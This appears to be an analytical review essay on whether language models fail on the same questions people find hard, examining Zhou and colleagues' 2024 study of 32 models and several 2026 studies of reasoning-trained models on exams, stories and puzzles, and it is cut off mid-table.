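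Mitchell's and Karpathy's explanations predict different results from training. If models fail for lack of practice, practising one type of easy problem should fix their failures on that type. If they generalise badly, they will learn to solve the problems they practised but still fail on similar-looking ones. Mitchell supports her case with an experiment in which irrelevant details in school word problems misled models. She dates the experiment to 2025, so it can't show whether 2026 models have the same weakness.

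Morris and colleagues also think that the frontier of what models can do "will likely remain" jagged. In the personal essay *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) suggests why people looking at the same models disagree so much about progress. Every model so far makes basic mistakes at something, so people who judge AI by its worst results see slow progress, while those who judge it by its best see fast progress. Coey thinks the gap between AI's best and worst results is still growing.

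### Users need to know where the errors are

A model could be safe to use even if its errors were unrelated to what people find hard. If it failed only on questions about events before 1900, users could check its answers to those and rely on the rest. Schellaert wants developers to make performance predictable and errors detectable, and this model would meet both goals. On this view, human difficulty is one way to identify the questions on which a model is reliable, and making models resemble humans is the wrong goal.

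Coey's economic argument supports part of this view. In his toy model, a project's output is the product of the results on each of its tasks, so one bad failure can ruin the whole project. If people can easily divide up the work, they give each task to the person or the language model, whichever does it better, and a language model with very uneven abilities becomes useful to work with.

Some made-up numbers show how large the effect can be. A project has three tasks, and a person succeeds at each one 90 percent of the time. An uneven model succeeds at two of them 99 percent of the time and at the third only 30 percent of the time. An even model succeeds at all three 92 percent of the time. If success on one task doesn't affect the others, these are the chances that the whole project succeeds:

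| Who does the work | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 73% |
| The uneven model alone | 29% |
| The even model alone | 78% |
| The person does the uneven model's weak task, and the model does the rest | 88% |
| The person does one task at random, and the uneven model does the rest | 47% |

The even model is slightly better than the person at every task, so the person can't improve on it. The uneven model is worse on average, but it and the person make the best team if the person knows which task to take over. A person who has to guess would do better working alone. Coey adds that some jobs don't divide into separate tasks, so the model's strengths and weaknesses can't be separated there.

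Morris and colleagues suggest ways to tell users about a model's weaknesses. Developers could publish a profile of its strengths and weaknesses, or include tasks it does badly in an introductory tutorial. The model could also decline a task in a weak area and recommend another model. They accept that such information might confuse people.

Neither work calls likeness to humans a mistake. Coey even calls alien unevenness the frightening feature of AI, because institutions have no experience handling it. People also need no training to judge what humans find hard, but they would have to learn any other boundary, perhaps again with each new model. Karpathy says models come without a manual and users have to find out for themselves where they work.

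### What would decide between them

The optimistic view depends most on its prediction that error rates on new, easy questions will keep falling towards zero as models become more capable. If those rates level off while scores on hard questions continue to rise, that would strengthen both Zhou and colleagues' case that developers are optimising for the wrong thing and Mitchell's case that the problem lies in how models learn. It wouldn't show which of them is right.

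Reasoning training may also change which problems models get wrong. It consists largely of practice on problems whose answers can be checked, so Karpathy's account predicts large gains in mathematics and code and smaller ones elsewhere. Within mathematics, the gains could come from removing errors on easy problems, which would bring a model closer to difficulty concordance, or from solving more of the hard ones. If a model solved more hard problems but kept making errors on easy ones, it would look more trustworthy, though its answers to easy problems would be no more reliable.

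It also matters whether the remaining errors on easy questions are random. Suppose a model gets one simple sum in fifty wrong, but a different one each time someone repeats the test. Users then have no particular sums to watch for, and the errors don't show that some simple sums are harder for the model than others. Asking each question several times and comparing the answers might catch most of the mistakes. If the model gets the same sums wrong every time, repetition won't help, but someone could identify them and warn users.

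Even a stable pattern of errors is useful only if people can learn it. The pattern might be too intricate to remember, or it might change whenever a company updates its model. People would then struggle to find a better guide to where a model fails than how hard they find the task themselves, even if errors followed that difficulty only loosely.

Whether it is useful for a model to fail on the inputs people find hard depends partly on how people use it. If it fails only on those inputs, users can stop checking its answers to easy questions. But people who want help with questions they tend to get wrong may be better off with a model that fails on different inputs.

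## Whether scaling and instruction tuning removed errors on easy inputs

AlphaGalileo quotes a 2022 prediction by Ilya Sutskever about the mismatch between what people find hard and what AI systems find hard: "maybe over time that discrepancy will diminish". Zhou and colleagues tested whether it had, using 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023, and concluded that it had not. Their study, published in *Nature* in September 2024, is the main evidence on what scaling and instruction tuning did to errors on easy inputs. But the models it tested are now several generations old, and some of the inputs at the easy end of its scales are harder than they sound.

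### Thirty-two models and five kinds of task

Ten of the models were OpenAI's, from the smallest GPT-3 to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Another ten were Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models, and the remaining twelve came from BigScience, the open scientific collaboration that built BLOOM. Seventeen of the 32 were base models, and the other fifteen had some form of instruction tuning.

Each model answered the same five sets of questions. The table shows the easiest and hardest examples that Zhou and colleagues print for each set, with each example's score on the 0–100 scale of expected human failure.

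| Benchmark | Items | What sets the order of difficulty | Lowest-scoring printed example | Highest-scoring printed example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120 (35) | A 22-digit number plus a 20-digit number (99) |
| Anagram | 1,570 | Number of letters | "efe" (18) | "elmtweoascnednkg" (97) |
| Locality | 2,341 | Obscurity of the named city | Largest city within 27 km of Toronto (92) | Largest city within 39 km of Akil (just under 100) |
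| Science | 1,544 | Human judgements | What happens when light shines through a diamond (37) | Missing reagents in a chemical reaction (just under 100) |
| Transforms | 730 | Length of the text and amount of editing | Extracting the domain from an email address (39) | Listing a patient's drugs alphabetically (65) |

The science set combines 1,000 basic multiple-choice questions with 544 graduate-level ones in biology, physics and chemistry. The transforms set, which is the closest to office work, has 73 tasks with ten items each. In one task, the model must cut 15 minutes from each keynote on a conference agenda and move the rest of the schedule forward.

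The researchers gave every model each item in 15 wordings, which they took or adapted from textbooks, exams, scientific papers and the internet. The models produced about 4.2 million answers, too many to read, so a program used pattern-matching rules to sort them into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The temperature was zero throughout, so random sampling can't explain the errors. Most of the models also had a limit on answer length, such as 72 tokens (words or fragments of words) for an anagram, which left little room to try out arrangements of the letters before answering.

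### How people set the difficulty scale

The scores come from a survey that Zhou and colleagues call S1. They recruited participants, mostly non-experts, through the online platform Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. Participants attempted some of the tasks and judged their difficulty, so the researchers could compare expectations with performance.

To turn a feature such as the number of letters into an expected failure rate, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 100:

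difficulty = 100 / (1 + e^(−a(f − b)))

Here f is the feature, b is the value of the feature at which people expect half of all people to fail, and a controls how steeply the curve rises. For anagrams, the printed scores for 3, 7 and 16 letters all fit a curve with b at about 7 letters and a at about 0.38. On that curve, the five-letter anagram "myyum", which o1-preview got wrong, would score about 32, and the 19-letter anagram of "electroluminescence", which it got right, would score about 99.

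The researchers fitted one curve for each benchmark, which let them place a sum and an anagram on the same scale. But a curve can fit a benchmark well overall and still be far off on the easiest inputs, where any safe region would be.

### More correct answers, mostly to harder questions

Every model was correct less often as human difficulty rose. The correlations between difficulty and correctness were high, except for BLOOM on addition. People's sense of difficulty was therefore a useful guide to where these models were more likely to fail.

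Larger and more heavily tuned models also gave more correct answers overall, but Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty low enough for errors to disappear. No LLaMA model reached 60 percent correct at the easiest level, even after tuning. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones.

The comparison between those two models is the most direct evidence that models improved on harder questions without improving much on easy ones. OpenAI's early models failed even at short sums, and later ones did get better at easy questions. But once a model got most easy questions right, the next version answered more of the harder questions correctly and still made many of the remaining errors on easy ones.

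On science questions, however, GPT-4 was almost perfect from the easiest up to medium difficulty, after the researchers subtracted the quarter of answers that a model could get right by guessing. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this exception in their results, but they also write that the latest models in all three families "are not securing any reliable operating area". That claim is too strong for GPT-4 on science, except for uses where even a few errors are too many, as they might be in a hospital.

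### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

The shares of wrong and correct answers both rose as OpenAI's models developed, because avoidant responses became rarer. Avoidance fell steeply from the smallest GPT-3 to text-davinci-003, a tuned model from 2022. It rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and almost vanished with GPT-4. The same shift was weaker in the LLaMA models.

According to Zhou and colleagues, the avoidant responses of base models were mostly stray text. Euronews (2024) therefore made earlier models sound more candid than they were when it reported that they would say they could not find an answer or needed more information. Stray text does protect users, who can see at once that it is useless, but it doesn't show that the model could tell which questions were beyond it, so the later models did not lose an ability to recognise their limits that the earlier ones had. A larger share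 of the tuned models' avoidant responses were admissions that they did not know, though not consistently, and these were too rare to make up for the overall fall in avoidance.

A model that could predict its own errors would decline more often as questions became harder, but almost none of these models did. The last three GPT models avoided harder questions more often in anagrams, locality and science, as did a few LLaMA models in anagrams and science, but only slightly. In some other cases, avoidance rose at first and then levelled off even as questions kept getting harder. Hard questions were therefore not a safe region either, because users could not rely on the models to decline them.

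### Separating size from tuning

GPT-3 and GPT-4 differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show what caused the change. OpenAI altered the training, the tuning and the moderation of outputs, and it has not disclosed GPT-4's size. BLOOM and LLaMA-2 allow a cleaner comparison. BLOOM comes in six sizes and LLaMA-2 in three, and each size has a base version and a tuned version that share their initial training. The largest BLOOM model took about 300 times as much computation to train as the smallest.

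Zhou and colleagues plotted the results against training computation, adding the four GPT-3 base models and the first LLaMA models. The tuned models avoided questions much less often than the base models and gave many more wrong answers. Scale alone had a similar effect. Larger base models were right more often, but also wrong considerably more often, because they produced fewer non-answers.

To measure this shift, the researchers took all the responses that were not correct and calculated what share of them were wrong answers:

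ultracrepidarianism = incorrect / (avoidant + incorrect)

The term "ultracrepidarianism" comes from an old word for people who give opinions on matters they know nothing about. Suppose a small base model gets 20 questions out of 100 right, gives 60 non-answers and gets 20 wrong. Its ultracrepidarianism is 25 percent, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 80 questions it didn't get right. If a larger, tuned model gets 50 right, gives 5 non-answers and gets 45 wrong, its figure is 45 out of 50, or 90 percent. The larger model gives more than twice as many correct answers and more than twice as many wrong answers as the small one.

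The pairs of base and tuned models are not perfectly matched. To fit BLOOMz, the tuned version of BLOOM, onto their hardware, the researchers stored its parameters at lower precision, but not those of the base version. The two families were also tuned differently. BLOOMz was trained further on many different tasks, using little more than 1 percent as much text as the base model had learned from. LLaMA-2's chat versions were trained on human preferences and went through several kinds of safety training. Wrong answers rose after both kinds of tuning, so the rise probably doesn't depend on one company's method.

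However, all of these paired models were much weaker than GPT-4 and still failed at many easy tasks. The pairs therefore can't show whether tuning would remove the last few errors on easy tasks from a model that had almost eliminated them.

### When people check the answers

A model's errors on easy inputs would matter less if people noticed them. In a second survey, S2, participants marked the models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. Marking an incorrect answer as correct is the dangerous mistake.

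Zhou and colleagues found few ranges of difficulty in which people missed errors rarely enough to make a safe operating region. Easy sums qualified, as did a wider range of anagrams. For the other three kinds of task, people missed too many errors even on easy questions.

Participants could recognise that a question was hard, and they could have answered "unsure", but they still often accepted wrong answers to hard questions. Landymore writes in *The Most Sophisticated AIs Are Most Likely to Lie, Worrying Research Finds*, a news report for Futurism, that participants misjudged answers between 10 and 40 percent of the time. If the higher figure applied to wrong answers, people would accept two in every five of them.

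People probably check answers better at work than participants did in the survey. Participants had little reason to look up a city's population, while someone planning deliveries to that city could lose a lot from a mistake. A chemist would also catch more errors in chemistry than the participants, who were mostly not experts. But participants knew they were supposed to look for errors, and most people who ask a chatbot an easy question are not looking for any.

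### How easy the easiest questions were

The leftmost group in Zhou and colleagues' charts holds the easiest thirtieth of a benchmark's questions, even if all of those questions are hard.

Locality shows the problem most clearly. The question about Toronto scores 92, meaning people expected 92 percent of others to get it wrong. Toronto is Canada's largest city, so few questions in the set can be about much better-known cities. Yet the question about Altea, a small town on the Spanish coast, scores only one point higher. The scale also leaves out the search radius, which ranged from 1 to 1,000 kilometres and surely affects how hard a question is.

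The researchers list locality among the benchmarks in which failure on "very simple" questions was especially evident. If the printed examples are representative, almost everyone expected people to fail these questions, so a user would have good reason to check the answers. The errors show that GPT-4 and LLaMA had gaps in their knowledge of geography, but they hardly show that the models failed on questions where people felt safe relying on them.

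The addition scores have a different flaw, which is that they are implausibly high for easy sums. The three printed sums have one, three and nine carries, and their scores fit a logistic curve on which a sum with no carries gets the lowest possible score, about 23. "3 + 7" has one carry, so it scores 35, the same as 24427 + 7120. The sum 3913 + 92, which the researchers use to illustrate an error that would surprise a user, has two carries and scores 50, which would mean that half of all adults get it wrong.

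Simple sums were also scarce. The researchers created the benchmark by generating 5,000 sums of two numbers, each 1 to 100 digits long, and then removing most of those in which both numbers were long. That procedure would leave only about a dozen sums, out of the remaining 3,142, in which both numbers have five digits or fewer. The easiest group has about 105 sums, which is roughly how many would have no carries. Nearly half of those would add a single digit to a much longer number, averaging about 50 digits. A careful person can do this by copying out the long number and changing its last digit. If a model drops a digit while copying, it has made a real error, but that error is weak evidence of how the model handles everyday sums.

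Anagrams are a better test of easy inputs. With up to 100 words of each length, the three-letter puzzles fill the two easiest groups, and people expected about 18 percent of others to fail on them. Some must be harder than that, because a random selection of three-letter words will include rare ones. GPT models still failed on enough short anagrams for Zhou and colleagues to call the discordance especially evident. These failures are good evidence that models and people find different inputs difficult. They are weak evidence that this puts users at risk, because the people in S2 usually caught the errors.

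For GPT-4, the case for hidden errors on easy inputs then rests mainly on the transforms, since it did well on the easier science questions. These tasks resemble real work, and a misplaced item in a reformatted list is easy to overlook. But their difficulty scores are the crudest of the five. The same formula covers all 73 tasks and counts only words and edits, so a short question that depends on an obscure fact is scored as easy. The researchers report that their automatic scoring rules were highly accurate, but if the rules misread even 1 or 2 percent of the answers, a model that never failed on easy items would appear to fail on some.

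LLaMA's results are harder to dismiss. No model in the family gets even 60 percent right at the easiest level, which is too low to be explained by a few obscure words or scoring mistakes. The LLaMA models had no safe region, though few people would have relied on them as much as on GPT-4.

### What the averages hide

Zhou and colleagues summarise each model with six indicators. Three measure how common correct answers are, how stable they are when the wording changes, and how closely they follow human difficulty. The other three measure the same things for prudent responses, which include avoidant ones. Each indicator is an average over the five benchmarks.

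An average of this kind can't reveal a safe region that exists in only one subject. Suppose a model has a concordance score of 100 in science and 20 in each of the other four benchmarks. Its average is 36, the same as that of a model that scores 36 in all five, but a user could rely only on the first model, and only for science questions below some level of difficulty. GPT-4's averages hide its strong science results in the same way, although the researchers also published separate charts for each benchmark, which show those results clearly.

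A model might also be reliable with one of the 15 wordings and poor with another. The researchers looked for a secure region under particular wordings and found that the tuned models were more stable, but their performance still varied in some cases at different levels of difficulty.

The indicators also show base models as more concordant with human difficulty than tuned ones. This is weak evidence that tuning made the models' errors less human-like, because most of the base models got few questions right, and the generality metric behind the indicator gives high scores to models that fail at nearly everything. On a scale with ten levels, a model whose errors are unrelated to difficulty would lose 33 points just by improving from 1 percent correct to 50 percent.

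A base model's few successes may also cluster among the easiest questions, which raises its score further. If a model gets half of the questions right at the easiest of the ten levels and none at the others, it scores 67. A tuned model that gets 90 percent right at the five easiest levels and 50 percent at the five hardest scores only 23. The base model is more predictable because it almost always fails, but anyone choosing between them would take the tuned model.

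The fall in concordance from base to tuned models is therefore weak evidence that tuning did any damage. The success rates at the easy end of each chart are better evidence because they show how often a user would get a wrong answer to an easy question. They support the more modest conclusion that, up to 2023, scaling and tuning had reduced errors on easy inputs but had not eliminated them in most of the subjects tested.

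### The critics and the newer models

Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected reactions from four academics who had not worked on the study. They generally praised the study, and most of their criticisms were about which models, people and tasks it covered.

Andreas Kaltenbrunner, of the Open University of Catalonia, objected that sums, anagrams and geographical questions are particularly hard for language models and that few people use models for them. His point is fair about how often users would meet these errors, but it applies less to the science questions and the transforms. The researchers had chosen simple tasks partly because they come in every degree of difficulty, such as anagrams of 3-letter to 20-letter words. They concede that they had no data on how often people use each of their wordings.

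Josep Curto, from the same university, noted that the participants were not experts. This hardly matters for sums and short anagrams, because almost everyone is expert enough, but it matters more for science. If GPT-4 failed on a question that only chemists find easy, the study would count the failure as expected, even though a chemist would not have expected it. The choice of participants could therefore hide some discordance as well as exaggerate it.

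The most common complaint was about the age of the models. Pablo Haya, of the Autonomous University of Madrid, pointed out that *Nature* had received the paper in June 2023, more than a year before publishing it. He thought its conclusions probably still held for GPT-4o and Llama 3, because their developers had built them much like their predecessors. He did not think they held for OpenAI's o1, which came out about two weeks before the study. When he tried the paper's example prompts on o1-preview by hand, he saw a significant improvement on problems where GPT-4 had failed.

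The researchers had anticipated this, and their paper excludes systems that use "sophisticated reasoning techniques" from its conclusions. Some press coverage was less careful. Landymore names o1 alongside GPT-4 as one of the models most prone to answering almost anything, although o1 was not among the 32 models.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues based their comments about o1 on informal examples they collected from four newer models. For each model, they show two pairs of questions in which the model solved a very hard question but failed a much easier one of the same kind. Among the easier questions, o1-mini missed a city question whose answer was Oslo, Claude missed one whose answer was Munich, and both Llama and o1-preview failed to find the word "yummy".

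The same document includes tasks from the hardest 1 percent of each benchmark. On many of these, the o1 models spent between 50 and more than 140 seconds reasoning and then gave a wrong answer instead of saying they could not solve the problem. For instance, o1-mini failed to solve an 18-letter anagram of "entrepreneurialism". These examples suggest that training a model to reason at length did not by itself teach it to decline to answer.

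Haya's test and the researchers' examples are compatible. He tried problems on which an older model had failed, so a better model was likely to do well on them. The researchers looked for failures and found eight suitable pairs. Even a model that got 999 out of 1,000 easy questions right would fail a few if someone tried several thousand. All of the models except Llama ran in their ordinary chat interfaces, where the same question can get a different answer each time, so some of the errors might have gone away on a second attempt. The examples therefore can't show whether such failures had become rarer since GPT-4, as Haya was suggesting.

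A rerun of the original study on newer models would settle that. Zhou and colleagues recommend their six indicators for "any existing or future LLM" and have made the questions, the models' answers and the survey data public. They encrypted the files so that companies scraping the web would not train on them by accident. But no one appears to have published a rerun with the same six indicators. Several of the same researchers have since moved to a different approach in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), also published in *Nature*.

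Wang (2026) also argues in *The Unreasonable Benchmark* that well-known tests such as FrontierMath measure the limits of what models can do but reveal little about their reliability on routine tasks, where models still often show weaknesses.

To find a safe region, a rerun would need many more easy questions than the original had. The easiest thirtieth of the transforms benchmark contains only about 24 questions. Even if a model answered all of them correctly, its failure rate on similar questions could still be as high as 12 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Asking each question in 15 wordings helps less than asking 15 different questions would, because a model that answers one version correctly will probably answer most of the others correctly too.

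## Whether reasoning-trained models fail where people struggle

Zhou and colleagues limited their conclusions to models that don't reason at length, so their study can't show whether reasoning training has made models more likely to fail where people struggle. Several studies from 2026 tested this by giving reasoning-trained models exam questions, stories and puzzles that people had also attempted.

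The research supports two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that models write longer reasoning on problems that take people longer, and the second is that models get wrong the problems that people get wrong. A model could write ten times as much on hard problems as on easy ones and still make just as many mistakes on the easy ones. The length of its reasoning would follow human difficulty, but that wouldn't help users decide which answers to check.

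### A Korean exam with reasoning off and on

*KCSAT-ML* provides the most detailed evidence on errors. It tested models on the 339 Korean exam questions that have published error rates, with reasoning off and with it on. With reasoning off, the prompt allowed only a final answer, with no working. With reasoning on, the model could work through the question first. In 26 of the 34 model families, both conditions used the same trained model. The other eight used a separately trained reasoning version when reasoning was on.

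Turning on reasoning usually raised accuracy greatly. GPT-5.1 went from 8.8 to 93.2 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 13.3 to 87.6 percent. The examinees had 100 minutes and could write out their working, so comparing models with them is fair only when reasoning is on.

Much of the improvement came from letting a model write out its reasoning before answering, rather than from reasoning training. The ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 6.5 percent when it had to answer at once and 54.6 percent when it could work through the question first. The reasoning-trained version scored 61.7 percent.

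The table shows how often the models were wrong at each level of difficulty, pooling all of them together.

| Examinees who got the question wrong | Questions | Model error rate, reasoning off | Model error rate, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or fewer (easy) | 148 | 54.3% | 17.0% |
| 51–75% (medium) | 113 | 67.5% | 30.3% |
| 76% or more (hard) | 78 | 74.7% | 41.4% |

Reasoning cut the error rate by about 37 percentage points on easy and medium questions and by 33 points on hard ones. The researchers conclude from a finer breakdown that the gains peak at intermediate difficulty, though the peak is barely visible in these three groups.

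Relative to the number of errors there were to remove, however, the gains were larger on easy questions. Reasoning removed 69 percent of the errors on easy questions but only 45 percent of those on hard ones. The remaining errors were therefore more concentrated on hard questions, which is a move towards concordance. Easy questions still accounted for about 27 percent of all errors, down from 37 percent. These averages mix weak and strong models, so they don't describe any particular model.

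Models also wrote more on the questions that more examinees missed. The correlation between the number of tokens and the examinees' error rate was 0.59, and each extra percentage point of human error was associated with about 102 more tokens. The accuracy gains from this extra length stopped growing beyond medium difficulty.

The exam questions are public, so models could have been trained on some of them. But GPT-5 did no worse on the 2025 exam, which took place after its training data ended, so memorised answers probably don't explain much of its success.

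### Easier questions lost to longer reasoning

Longer reasoning sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one, which researchers call overthinking. *KCSAT-ML* looked for it in the 204 questions that fewer than 60 percent of examinees missed, counting those that a model usually got right with reasoning off and usually got wrong with reasoning on. There were 11 such questions for Qwen3-VL-32B, 7 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 4 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

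About 38 percent of examinees missed one of the questions that GPT-OSS-120B stopped getting right when it reasoned more. The correct answer was 4, which the model first reached in 576 tokens. With more reasoning, it wrote 3,000 to 4,000 tokens and answered 4√13 or 16 in all five attempts. On a textbook question about a geometric series, it wrote about 32,000 tokens and was still wrong.

Reasoning length may not explain all of these losses. The two Qwen counts compare an ordinary model with a separately trained reasoning version. When the researchers kept the same model and changed only the prompt, each Qwen model lost 3 questions, so the different training could account for most of the original losses. Some answers with reasoning "off" also contained a fair amount of reasoning, as the 576 tokens show, so those cases compare shorter with longer reasoning. Chance may have contributed too, because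 longer reasoning can add random errors.

However, 11 out of 204 understates how often Qwen3-VL-32B used extra reasoning and got a question wrong that it had previously solved, because the 204 include questions it got wrong in both conditions. The denominator should be the number of questions it solved before the extra reasoning.

For most models, these losses are small compared with the gains. The exception is GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 74.9 percent when prompted for only an answer and 67.6 percent when prompted to solve the problem. It wrote more than 1,800 tokens on average even under the answer-only prompt, so it was already reasoning, and the additional reasoning seems to have caused more errors than it fixed.

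### Different slopes for weak and strong models

The *KCSAT-ML* researchers sort their fitted lines, which relate each model's error rate to the examinees', into three patterns:

- In the *no-reasoning* pattern, the model fails at almost everything, and the line is high and nearly flat.
- In the *human-aligned* pattern, the slope is close to 1, so the model's errors increase about as fast as people's do, though the model is worse than people overall.
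- In the *below-cohort* pattern, the slope is under 0.4, and the model makes fewer errors than people across the whole range.

Turning reasoning on moved weak models towards the human-aligned pattern and strong models away from it, as the slopes of five models show.

| Model | Slope, reasoning off | Slope, reasoning on | Highest score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.44 | 0.88 | 18.3% |
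| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.63 | 0.84 | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 93.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.18 | 0.01 | 99.4% |

With reasoning on, Qwen3-VL-2B has the most human-like slope, but it gets more than four in five questions wrong, so hardly anyone would rely on it. GPT-5.1's fitted error rate rises by only about 8 percentage points between a question that 20 percent of examinees missed and one that 80 percent missed. High accuracy alone flattens the slope, so this small rise doesn't show that GPT-5.1's errors are unrelated to difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro's slope is based on only about two errors.

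The fitted lines also contain a mistake. The paper reports a slope of 0.14 and an intercept of −9.4 percent for GPT-5.1 with reasoning on. That line gives an error rate of 4.6 percent even for a question that every examinee missed, but the model got at least 6.8 percent of all the questions wrong, so a line fitted to its results could not be that low. The slopes might still be right, but they need checking against the underlying data.

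### What the reasoning-gain score measures

The *KCSAT-ML* researchers designed Difficulty-aligned Reasoning Gain (DRG) to tell apart models that have the same accuracy but fail at opposite ends of the difficulty scale. The calculation starts with the share of questions on which a model does worse than the examinees:

F = questions where the model's error rate is higher / questions where the two rates differ

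The researchers calculate F separately for easy and hard questions, with reasoning off and at the first level of reasoning they tested. DRG is the improvement on hard questions minus the improvement on easy ones:

DRG = (F_hard,off − F_hard,on) − (F_easy,off − F_easy,on)

A positive score means that reasoning closed more of the gap with people on hard questions. It does not indicate where the remaining failures are, as an example with three invented models shows.

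| Model | F on easy, off | F on hard, off | F on easy, on | F on hard, on | DRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 80% | 40% | 10% | +30 |
| Q | 80% | 80% | 10% | 40% | −30 |
| R | 40% | 100% | 10% | 40% | +30 |

P and R have the same DRG score, but with reasoning on, P falls behind people mostly on easy questions and R mostly on hard ones. Q and R have opposite scores, although their results with reasoning on are identical. Anyone who wants a model that fails where people struggle would prefer Q or R to P, but DRG can't identify them.

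In the paper's opening illustration, two models each solve seven questions out of ten. According to the caption, the model with a score of +18 fails where people fail, and the one with −4 fails on questions people find easy. But when two models start from the same point, as P and Q do, the formula gives the higher score to the model with more of its remaining failures on easy questions.

The researchers' check against the slopes also contradicts the caption. Across 17 model families, a higher DRG generally went with a larger drop in slope when reasoning was turned on (a correlation of −0.81), meaning that errors followed human difficulty less steeply than before.

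DRG also compares the model with human examinees, who are much easier to beat on hard questions. A model that fails four out of five attempts still counts as better than people on a question that 90 percent of examinees missed, while a single failure in five makes it count as worse on a question that only 10 percent missed. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores +24.3 even though its accuracy improved by about the same amount on hard and easy questions.

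The paper contrasts this model with Claude Sonnet 4, which scores −4.0, and describes their accuracy as comparable, but in its full results their top scores are 49.3 and 31.9 percent. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 are a better comparison because their accuracies are closer, at 93.2 and 94.1 percent, and they score +18.0 and −4.0. Reasoning evidently improved these two models on different questions. To learn whether their last 20 or so errors fall on easy or hard questions, someone would have to count them directly.

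### Stories that mislead people and models

Models' errors match human difficulty more closely in a test of everyday explanation. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, studied reasoning to the best explanation of incomplete evidence. Each of 160 items gave the beginning and end of a short story and two possible accounts of what happened in between. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act." The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, not that he jumped up in front of everyone.

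Arthur analysed responses from 120 people who each answered 40 items, and tested seven reasoning-trained models and one ordinary model. People were right 78.8 percent of the time. After adjusting for item length, the share of people who got an item right had a correlation of 0.668 with the share of models that did. People averaged 84.6 percent on items that at least three-quarters of the models got right, but only 48.7 percent, about what they would get by guessing, on items that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong.

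These figures are averages over eight models, which hides how individual models differ. The correlation for DeepSeek-R1 alone was lower, at 0.53. People got 82.5 percent right on the items R1 solved and 47.8 percent on those it missed. Together with people's average across all items, these figures imply that R1 missed about 17 of the 160.

Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning about the items, since a model that had memorised the answers would have missed few of them. The errors may instead be shared because some of the official answers are debatable. The items come from a dataset in which people wrote the explanations and a program kept the pairs that were hardest to tell apart. If most readers prefer the answer marked wrong, people and models will appear to fail together when they are actually agreeing. New judges could reread the items that both missed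 to determine how often this happened.

*KCSAT-ML* is less open to this objection because anyone can verify the answers to mathematics questions. But models could closely match people on stories even if the answers contained no mistakes, because they learn from human writing, which contains the same assumptions about everyday life that mislead readers. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on everyday causal reasoning and also found similar errors. People tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so inattention doesn't explain them. The correlation was 0.89, but it compares category averages, which hide differences between individual questions.

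### Similar mistakes on different puzzles

On abstract puzzles, reasoning-trained models make the same kinds of mistake as people but tend to make them on different puzzles. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, used ARC, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of grids and has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

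The researchers compared previously collected answers from more than 1,700 people with answers from two models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. They ran GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and collected ten answers per puzzle in each setting. They compared success rates on 400 puzzles.

The models' success rates on individual puzzles agreed only weakly with people's, with rank correlations between 0.30 and 0.34. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy rose from 25 percent at low reasoning effort to 72 percent at high effort, passing the human average of about 60 percent, but its agreement with people stayed within that range. The model settings agreed more with each other, at 0.49 to 0.82, although three of the four settings belong to the same model. Because the puzzles are public, training data may include some of them, which would make the models' successes depend less on difficulty.

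To study the mistakes, LeGris and colleagues started from a short program that carries out a puzzle's correct rule. A language model proposed small changes to the program, and they kept any altered version that produced a wrong answer a person or model had given. These versions gave a possible explanation for about half of people's errors and 51 to 63 percent of the models' errors.

In one puzzle, the solver has to colour every shape blue except the odd one out, which should be red. The most common human mistake matches a rule that makes the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not the third. Both people and models often settled on rules that were too simple or explained only some of the examples. Stronger models made errors that were harder to tell from human ones. Programs trained to tell the two apart did not reliably beat chance for Qwen3.5-27B or for GPT-OSS-120B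 at high effort.

A mistake that looks human may be easier to understand afterwards, but it doesn't help a user decide which puzzles to check. It could even be harder to notice if the person checking finds the same wrong rule plausible.

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found slightly stronger agreement on questions about code deliberately made hard to read. Correlations with human accuracy ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 for four small reasoning-trained models and were close to zero for models tuned for coding or for following instructions. The most accurate of the four reasoning-trained models was not the one that matched people best. This is some of the more direct evidence that reasoning training can make errors more human-like, but the four models are far smaller than the ones most people use.

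### Dutch puzzles that nobody solved

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is the newest model in any of these comparisons. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) tests it on 200 Dutch word puzzles. Each puzzle gives three clues to different meanings of one word. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession lead to "advocaat", which is the coach's surname, a drink similar to eggnog and the Dutch word for a lawyer.

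Three Dutch speakers attempted each puzzle, and people were right 54 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 69.9 percent of the time with reasoning off and 88.8 percent with reasoning at its maximum. Van Noord and Voors also report accuracy by how many of the three people solved each puzzle. Converting those figures into error rates gives:

| People who solved the puzzle | Puzzles | GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate, reasoning off | GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate, reasoning on |
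|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 53.5% | 27.5% |
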